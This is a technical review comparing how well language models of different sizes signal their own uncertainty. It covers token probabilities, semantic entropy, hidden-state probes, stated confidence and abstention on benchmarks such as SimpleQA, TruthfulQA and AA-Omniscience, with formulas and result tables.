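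$$E(y)=\frac{1}{L}\bigl[\ln q(y\mid\text{true})-\ln q(y\mid\text{false})\bigr]$$

They average this over five pairs of openings. A rare name makes a statement less probable after both openings in a pair, which cancels out much of its effect.

AUROC generally rose with size in Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) and Qwen3.5 (0.8B to 9B). The statements were the same throughout, so the rise can't be explained by the change in errors that complicates other comparisons. In Gemma 4, though, the 4B model had a higher AUROC than the 12B. Each result is an average over base and instruction-tuned versions and several prompts, so these patterns may not hold for every setup.

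Averaged over all the models, the score distinguished true from false statements better in English (AUROC 0.78) than in Hindi (0.58) or Thai (0.60). After Srey and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities, however, calibration was worse in English, with an ECE of 0.158 compared with about 0.06 in Hindi and Thai. The error was probably low in Hindi and Thai because confidence stayed near 50% and about half the statements were true.

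## Agreement between samples and readings of hidden states, compared across sizes

Token probabilities and P(True) rate a single answer, while semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. In its best-known test, semantic entropy worked about equally well in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes, which read a model's hidden activations, improve with model size in some experiments but not in others. This seems to depend on the task and the number of labelled examples available.

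### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar and colleagues calculate semantic entropy in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question from the model.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. A language model judges whether each answer entails the other, and two answers share a group only if the entailment holds in both directions.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$:

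$$\text{SE}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)$, or 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A split of seven and three gives 0.61, so the score depends on both the size of the largest group and how the other answers are divided. A system that uses semantic entropy rejects the questions with the highest values.

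Plain entropy doesn't group answers by meaning, so it treats "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different answers. The full version of semantic entropy also weights each answer by its token probabilities. The simpler version above only counts answers, but it performs about as well and works with models whose probabilities are hidden.

Grouping can separate compatible answers. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers went into different groups. The entropy was high even though every sample agreed with the reference answer.

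### Results from 7B to 70B

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat and instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of 400 test questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions.

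The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all families and sizes. If about half the answers are right, a model's average over five sets of 400 questions has a standard error of about 0.01, so this range is only slightly wider than chance would produce. P(True) seemed to improve with size, as it had in Kadavath and colleagues' study. Its disadvantage relative to semantic entropy may therefore be smaller in today's models, which are far more capable than these six from 2023.

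A larger model can still be more useful at the same AUROC because it makes fewer errors. At an AUROC of 0.79, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% halves AUGRC, from 0.178 to 0.089.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can detect only errors that vary from sample to sample, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D. If training on faulty text had made the model answer G12D every time, all ten answers would fall into one group. The entropy would be 0, the same as if every answer were correct, and drawing more samples wouldn't help.

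This limits how high the AUROC can go. Let $r$ be the share of wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. Since no score can be lower than 0, a right answer can at best tie with one of these errors, and ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC}\le(1-r)+\frac{r}{2}=1-\frac{r}{2}$$

An average AUROC of 0.79 therefore implies that, on average, the model gave the same wrong answer in every sample for at most 42% of its errors. If a model is 80% accurate and repeats 42% of its errors in this way, rejecting every answer with an entropy above 0, the strictest possible threshold, leaves claims that are at most about 90% accurate.

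If varying errors decrease faster than repeated ones as model size increases, $r$ rises and the highest possible AUROC falls. The results from 7B to 70B show no sign of this, but they are weak evidence about models with much higher accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations are a main kind of error, because semantic entropy performed better than a trained classifier that could in principle also detect other kinds. But the classifier was trained on only 400 examples for each set of questions, and probes can require thousands.

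### Semantic entropy for biographies

Longer text requires another step, because a model that rewrites a sentence of a biography may write about the person's family instead of their job, a difference unrelated to truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They split the text into 150 claims, and a language model wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions.

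This score had a higher AUROC and AURAC than a version of P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true, though P(True) narrowly overtook it at higher rejection ratios. The experiment used only one model and 150 claims, so it isn't evidence about the effect of model size.

### Changing the temperature before sampling

How well semantic entropy works also depends on the sampling temperature. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, used examples with known answers to fit one temperature for each combination of model and question set. The model then sampled ten answers at that temperature, and software grouped them as before. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, using the version of semantic entropy that counts answers.

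| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The fitted temperature also made rejection curves steeper. On SQuAD, accuracy on the retained answers improved even when the system rejected few answers, while on TriviaQA it improved mostly at high rejection ratios.

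This is consistent with the proof that recalibration leaves a rejection curve unchanged, because that proof applies only to confidence scores that have already been computed. Here the temperature changes the token probabilities before the model samples, which affects which answers it produces and how many fall into each group.

This can change how questions rank, as temperature scaling of a whole distribution can. The entropy is 0.67 both when two answers split 60–40 and when one answer has 88% and twelve others have 1% each. If the answers are single tokens, a temperature of 2 raises the entropy to only 0.69 with two answers but to 2.08 with thirteen, so a system would reject the question with thirteen answers much earlier.

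Lamb and colleagues also changed which answer counts as the model's. Farquhar and colleagues graded a separate answer sampled at a low temperature, which might not belong to the largest group. Lamb and colleagues took the answer from the group with the highest confidence, which raised the AUROC on SQuAD from 0.707 to 0.780 at the fitted temperature. Some of the gain may come from lenient grading, because they counted the system as correct if any of up to four answers from that group was correct.

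All three of their models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they couldn't test the effect of size, but their results weaken the evidence that semantic entropy works equally well at every size. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted temperature raised AUROC by 0.08 to 0.21 over a temperature of 1, the setting Farquhar and colleagues used. That is far more than the range of 0.03 across the six models Farquhar and colleagues tested. If small and large models need different temperatures, comparing them at the same one could hide an effect of size.

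### Probes on a model's own trivia answers

A probe is often a logistic regression. It takes the activations $h$ at one layer and one token, and estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the answer is correct:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the language model. The vector $h$ has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, so a probe trained on few labelled examples can easily fit accidental patterns.

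In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models, using each model's answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. They compared the probes with output confidence, the length-adjusted probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of probe | AUROC of output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 117M | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
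| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that models below about 400 million parameters have no usable signal in their activations. Their table supports this only weakly, because GPT-2 Small's probe scored higher than the probes for the two largest models. GPT-2 Small got only 66 questions right, so the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.04. The probe scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of five token positions.

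Output confidence scored higher than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap was 0.101, for Pythia 6.9B, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.157. The four Pythia models are the best guide to the effect of size because they were trained on the same text. Their score for output confidence rose with each increase in size, from 0.575 to 0.761, while the probe scored highest at 1.4B.

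One advantage of a probe is that, like P(IK), it can work before the model writes anything. But probes on the activations at that point had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66 for the four models with more than one billion parameters, so a system that relied on one would make many mistakes.

### Probe error against model size and labels

Results are clearer with much larger training sets. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs of short statements from a database of facts. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the Marine Corps. They trained probes on up to a million labelled statements for each of 20 base models from five families, then tested the probes on 36,000 other statements. Their main probe reads every layer at every token.

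They define probe error as one minus AUROC. For the seven Qwen2.5 models, the error with a million labels fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. With $N$ as the number of parameters in billions, the fitted curve is

$$E(N)=0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

so each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.86. The factor was 0.76 for Qwen3.5, 0.79 for Gemma 4, 0.89 for OLMo 3 and 0.93 for Ministral 3. A model ten times larger would therefore have about 60% less error at the Qwen3.5 rate, but only about 21% less at the Ministral 3 rate.

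Larger models also needed fewer labels. With $D$ labels, the error for Qwen2.5 is roughly

$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\bigl(0.5-E(N)\bigr)\frac{3400}{3400+D\sqrt N}$$

With no labels, the formula gives an error of 0.5, which is chance. As $D$ grows, the error falls toward $E(N)$. It fell halfway there with about 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model. The AUROCs below come from this formula, whose typical error is about 0.03.

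| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The probes in Roy and colleagues' study may therefore have performed poorly because they had too few labels rather than because the signal was weak. Each probe was trained on about 400 answers, and the formula predicts an AUROC of only about 0.60 for a 7B model with that many labels. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different probes and tasks.

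The difference in tasks matters for rejection. Like Srey and colleagues, Wu and Wei gave every model the same statements, so a change in the mix of mistakes can't explain the improvement. Some of it probably comes from larger models knowing more facts, since a probe can't show whether someone served in the Army or the Marine Corps if the model never learned anything about that person. A model's own false claims may also be harder to detect than false statements it is given, as Kadavath and colleagues found with P(True).

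Size has a less consistent effect on probes of models' own work. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would solve mathematics problems, using activations from before and after the model wrote a question to a teacher. The probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. Higher accuracy alone could explain this change, because a probe that always predicted the model's average accuracy would get the same scores if the two models solved about 80% and 86% of the problems. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports nearly the same AUROC for a confidence probe on a 4B model (0.814) and an 8B model (0.809).

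### When a probe beats the model's own output

A probe can reach a high AUROC without finding anything hidden, because some questions are obviously hard and some wrong answers look wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a classifier using only features of the text reached an AUROC of 0.778 for the 4B model and 0.773 for the 8B model. The probe's AUROC was about 0.036 higher at both sizes.

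*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Adding hidden states to token probabilities and features of the question raised AUROC by about 0.05. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the other features. The difficulty of the question can't explain this difference, since both answers in a pair share the same question. However, right answers tended to reach their conclusion later in the text, and the probe's signal tracked this timing.

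In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) removed most such clues by having models judge whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. The models had to answer yes or no, and Qwen3-0.6B answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

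The model's output still contained a good confidence signal. The researchers measured the margin, the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", which is close to P(True) before conversion into a probability. The margin was positive for every conclusion but tended to be larger for valid ones.

| Model | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | Advantage of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
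| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

Moving the cut-off between yes and no raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, without access to its activations. This correction doesn't change how claims rank by confidence, so someone rejecting the lowest-ranked claims wouldn't need it. The probe was clearly better only for the smallest model.

These controls have limits, since a probe given the conclusion without the premises still reached an AUROC of 0.817 because some edits made a sentence less plausible. When the edit only rearranged who did what to whom, that probe's AUROC fell to 0.592, while the probe also given the premises reached 0.915, so the fuller probe was detecting more than plausibility.

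When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. For the 4B model, these features had an AUROC of 0.947 under the strict definition of correctness, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states.

The margin may work unusually well on logic puzzles. Villuri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues that scored candidate answers to factual questions using either hidden states or token probabilities. It found a relative gap of 40% in favour of hidden states. The small gap at 4B and 8B may therefore not hold for factual questions.

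### A rejection test on retrieved documents

*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of rejecting a probe's least confident predictions. The probe predicts whether a set of documents contains enough evidence to answer a question, too little evidence or conflicting evidence. Accuracy here is the share of these predictions that are right. It doesn't measure whether the model's answer is true.

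Each test item has a question and five documents, with the original names replaced by invented ones so that a model can't answer from memory. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. Across 12 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy was about 82% with no rejection, compared with 33% for guessing. It rose to 88.8% at 80% coverage and 94.3% at 50% coverage.

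The three Qwen3.5 base models allow a comparison within one family.

| Model | All predictions | 80% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 84.6% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.7% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.2% | 96.7% | 99.4% |

The 9B and 27B models had nearly the same accuracy before rejection, so differences in initial accuracy hardly affect the comparison. The 27B model was clearly more accurate at both lower coverages. The formula for the gain from rejection implies that the least confident fifth of its predictions was 69% accurate, compared with 76% for the 9B model, so its confidence was better at picking out mistakes. The difference is larger than sampling error on 1,435 test items would explain, but it comes from one pair of models on a task about evidence.

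### Whether internal confidence drives abstention

In the methods described so far, software outside the model decides which claims to reject. A model can also abstain by itself, and Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does so because its internal confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they gave models factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

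When GPT-4o could abstain by choosing a fifth option, it answered 43% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. Its earlier confidence predicted whether it would abstain much better than the difficulty of the question did. But abstention was a weak filter for wrong answers, because GPT-4o would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, assuming its answers would otherwise have stayed the same.

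To test for a causal link, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred it only slightly. The model had answered all 50 correctly. Subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other gave a confidence vector, $v=\bar h_{\text{high}}-\bar h_{\text{low}}$. The researchers then added a multiple of this vector at a chosen layer while the model processed 500 other questions:

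$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model toward low confidence and a positive one toward high confidence. From the most negative $\alpha$ to the most positive, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. In a statistical breakdown, 67.1% of the effect came from the model shifting probability from abstaining to the other options, and 26.2% came from a change in how readily it abstained at a given level of confidence.

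The experiment shows that a direction in the activations can control abstention, but it's less clear that this direction represents confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues built it from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may partly represent a preference for one option over the other. The direction also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Gemma was about 51% accurate on the additional questions it answered at the high-confidence extreme, if the steering left its other answers unchanged. That is only eight points below its accuracy on the questions it answered at the low-confidence extreme.

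Pushing activations toward "correct" also doesn't supply missing knowledge. Roy and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations of all seven of their models, at six strengths, and this corrected none of the wrong answers.

In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, then later decide whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. In four models without extended reasoning, on two sets of questions, confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. Token probabilities mostly predicted the two about equally well. They were also better at detecting errors, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal scale.

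Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was right. In the activations of two Gemma models, the direction associated with the decision to abstain was nearly at right angles to the one associated with correctness. A model can therefore become more willing to answer rather than abstain without getting better at telling which of its answers are true.

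## Stated confidence, from small open models to released frontier systems

Users of commercial systems often have to rely on the confidence a model states, which was a poor guide to correctness in Kumaran's tests. Larger models tend to state percentages closer to their accuracy, but mostly because they are right more often. On some tests, a 12B model's percentages separate right answers from wrong ones no better than a 1B model's.

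### Asking a model for a number

A model can be asked for its confidence in a single sentence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked for a best guess and a confidence percentage. Shen asked for an option letter and a whole-number confidence, as in "B, 85". Meyer and colleagues tried asking for the number along with the answer and in a second request. They also asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from one to get the confidence.

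Software then has to find the number in the reply, which can be difficult with small models. Llama 3.2 1B followed Shen's format exactly in only 27.7% of its replies, though a more lenient program recovered a confidence value from 71.6% of them. The other ten models gave a usable number more than 99% of the time.

The model generates the number as ordinary text, like the rest of its reply. For example, a model might give "90" a probability of 0.8 and "70" a probability of 0.2 after one answer, then 0.55 and 0.45 after another. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model writes 90 both times, and a reader can't tell from the number that the probabilities differed.

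Models also tend to repeat certain confidence values. Across Shen's 22 combinations of model and test, they used about 20 different values on average. Each test had hundreds of questions, so many claims had the same confidence.

A model may state quite different confidence in the same answer depending on how it is asked. DeepSeek Flash answered 90.9% of Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions correctly. When it stated its confidence along with each answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.029. When it was asked about the same answers in a second request, its confidence averaged only 0.776 and its ECE was 0.133.

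### Larger and smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and used it to compare GPT-4o and o1-preview with their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by the percentage confidence the model stated and compared that confidence with each group's accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and checked whether the most common answer's share of the samples matched how often answers with that share were correct.

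The larger model in each pair was better calibrated by both measures. All four models stated percentages that were too high, but o1-preview's answer frequencies roughly matched its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found worse calibration in many post-trained models, whose samples agreed too often. The counting method may explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching text, so an answer worded in several ways got a lower frequency, which would offset some overconfidence.

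Differences in accuracy make the effect of size on calibration hard to judge. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 8.6%. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, so the maximum possible calibration error was about 62 points for GPT-4o and 91 for GPT-4o mini.

The choice of questions also exaggerates overconfidence. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Suppose a calibrated model is 80% confident on 100 questions and gets 80 right. If the writers discard 40 of those 80 because all four models also got them right, the model is left with 40 correct answers out of 60, and it looks overconfident because its accuracy is now 67%.

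Models could also decline to answer. The last two columns below follow from the counts that Wei and colleagues report.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given | Wrong answers as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 21% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 9% | 99% |
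| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 39% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 11% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 47% | 84% |

Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview declined far fewer questions than their smaller versions. On questions they didn't get right, they were more likely than the smaller versions to give a wrong answer instead of declining. But the answers they gave were much more accurate, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. How often a model declines therefore doesn't show how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

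### Eleven open models from 0.5B to 14B

Shen's study covers more model sizes and uses only public models. It tested eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on two multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The study used 200 questions from each test to fit corrections and thresholds, leaving 1,271 ARC-Challenge questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions for measurement. The models made 25,168 predictions in all, on a single laptop.

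Before running the models, Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so always choosing "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy would have scored 24.8%. Without the shuffling, a small model that tended to choose "A" would have received a misleadingly high score.

The table shows the five Qwen2.5 models.

| Size | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
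|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

On ARC, ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023, with one small reversal between the 1.5B and 3B models. AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.655. A model would get an AUROC of 0.655 if it gave the same confidence to all its right answers and 69% of its wrong ones, and a lower confidence to the rest.

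Calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed about the same. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. A model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level. From the table, the sums for the five sizes in order are 83%, 88%, 98%, 92% and 94% on ARC, and 86%, 84%, 98%, 90% and 91% on TruthfulQA. The models therefore seem to have been about equally confident on both tests, although their accuracy was 11 to 24 points lower on TruthfulQA.

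An extreme case shows why this kind of improvement doesn't help rejection. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for every claim and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.30. If a larger version also always states 90% but is right 88% of the time, its ECE is 0.02. Rejecting low-confidence claims can't raise the accuracy of either model, because every claim has the same score.

Gemma 3 12B came close to this on ARC. Its accuracy was 89.2% and its ECE only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, which is within sampling error of chance. The 1B version had an AUROC of 0.516. On TruthfulQA the 12B model's AUROC was much higher, at 0.640, so a model's stated confidence can be useful on one test but not on another. In the Llama family, ECE on ARC fell from 0.546 at 1B to 0.164 at 8B, while AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.538.

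A low ECE doesn't require a large model either. Shen corrected the stated confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a shift to labelled examples. This lowered the 0.5B model's ECE on ARC to 0.022, about the same as the 14B model's before any correction. AUROC stayed at 0.522 because the correction doesn't change how the claims rank by confidence. In effect, the correction lowered the small model's confidence to around its accuracy of 34%, but that confidence was still almost no help in choosing which answers to withhold.

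Temperature scaling often couldn't do even this. It can lower a stated confidence of 90% toward 50% but never below it, so a model that is right a quarter of the time stays at least 25 points overconfident. In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitted temperature reached the highest value Shen allowed, and ECE stayed close to the gap between 50% and the model's accuracy.

### Thresholds for a 20% error limit

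Shen then used the finite-sample bound described earlier to look for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate below 20%. The table shows the three combinations that passed.

| Model and test | Error with no rejection | Coverage at the threshold | Error among kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

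On ARC, both models' error rates were already well under the limit without rejection, so the result mostly reflects their accuracy. Stated confidence made a meaningful difference only on TruthfulQA, but the formula for the gain from rejection implies that about 73% of the answers withheld there were right. Gemma 3 12B got no threshold on ARC despite an error rate of 10.8%, perhaps because it happened to make more mistakes on the 200 labelled questions.

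No threshold passed at an error limit of 10%, partly because the labelled sample was small. With about 20 candidate thresholds, a threshold that keeps all 200 labelled answers can pass only if at most eight are wrong, an observed error rate of 4%. The most accurate model in the study had about twice that error rate.

Thresholds also failed to carry over between tests. Shen chose thresholds on ARC for five models and applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five exceeded the 20% limit by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B kept 95.9% of its answers, and about half of those were wrong. These results would be expected if models state roughly the same confidence on easy and hard tests.

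The Qwen family's improvement in AUROC may depend on the prompt. Shen retested Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt. Their AUROCs had ranged from 0.489 to 0.629 with the original prompt, but all three were between 0.54 and 0.58 with the new one, and the 14B model's lead mostly disappeared. Shen takes the retest as evidence that overconfidence doesn't depend on one prompt, which seems right, since median confidence stayed at 0.90 or above.

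### Definite verdicts on 5,000 fact-checked claims

A model can also show confidence by committing to an answer. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, two Mistral models and four OpenAI models. Most prompts were just the claim and a question such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language. Two people read each reply and recorded a verdict only if the model had called the claim true or false without hedging, so a reply hedged with "probably" counted as no verdict.

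Their "certainty rate" is coverage, the share of claims that received a verdict, and their "selective accuracy" is retained accuracy. Llama 2 7B gave verdicts on up to 88% of claims, depending on the prompt, and around 60% of those verdicts were right. Answering "false" every time would have been about as accurate, since 59% of the claims were false. GPT-4o reached a retained accuracy of up to 89%, but its coverage fell below 40% on complex or ambiguous claims.

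Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability and more competent people underestimate theirs. The comparison fits the small models reasonably well but is less convincing for the more capable ones, because a low certainty rate isn't a prediction of low accuracy. A model that gives verdicts on 40% of claims and gets 89% of those right may have withheld verdicts on the claims it would have got wrong, as a rejection system should.

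The pattern persisted when the researchers compared accuracy on a common set of claims, so answering easier claims cannot alone explain GPT-4o's apparent accuracy. A stronger objection is that coverage depends on instructions as well as confidence. When the prompt described the model as a professional fact-checker and asked for structured output, the smaller models gave verdicts much more often, while the GPT models changed little. The nine models also come from different companies and years, so they differ in more than size.

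These results are the opposite of those in the SimpleQA table, where the larger Claude 3 and o1 models declined fewer questions than the smaller ones. Evidently, size alone doesn't determine how often a model abstains.

### Stated confidence in two released models

Stated confidence separated correct answers from errors much better in two released models than in any model in Shen's study. On Meyer and colleagues' 99 trivia questions, the confidence stated with each answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Measuring confidence by agreement with three more samples gave only 0.765 and 0.790. The exact values are uncertain because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, but both models' AUROCs for stated confidence are well above Shen's best result of 0.655.

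Rejecting low-confidence answers left both DeepSeek and Sonnet with an average error rate of about 1% on the remaining answers (the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.009 for each). Rejecting answers at random would have left the error rate at 9% for DeepSeek and 8% for Sonnet.

These results don't show that model size was responsible, because the models also differ from Shen's in their later training and were given a different task. A multiple-choice test supplies plausible wrong answers, whereas a model answering a trivia question freely may be able to detect that it has no definite answer. Wording still matters for strong models. When Meyer and colleagues asked about Sonnet's answers in a second request, AUROC was 0.959 with the original wording, but 0.927 and 0.909 with two equivalent wordings.

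### Abstention in the newest systems

Published results for the newest commercial models mostly measure whether they decline to answer, without collecting a confidence for each claim. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one such test, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. It began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If $i$ answers are wrong, $p$ are partly correct and the model declines $a$ questions, then

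$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, as in the last column of the SimpleQA table. People often describe it as how often a model guesses, but it also counts wrong answers the model is confident in.

The rates for leading models in October and November 2026 differed widely. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for accuracy on these questions. Claude Opus 5.5's was 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model.

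The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. With accuracy $A$, hallucination rate $h$ and net score $n$, all written as fractions,

$$n=A-h(1-A)$$

Any two of these give the third, so we can estimate coverage and retained accuracy. The estimates below treat partly correct answers as withheld.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Retained accuracy |
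|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | 69% | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 48 | 50% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 54 | 11% | 63% | 93% |

Carbon gives the fewest correct answers of the three, but the answers it does give are much more reliable. This may be because its confidence is a better indicator of errors, or because it requires more confidence before answering.

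The test can't distinguish these explanations because it measures each model at one operating point rather than along a full rejection curve. Suppose Opus 5.5 declined another 20% of the questions, bringing its coverage down to Carbon's. Its retained accuracy would stay at 79% if it chose them at random, but would match Carbon's if about two-thirds of the newly declined answers were wrong. Drawing the full curve would require an answer and a confidence score for every question.

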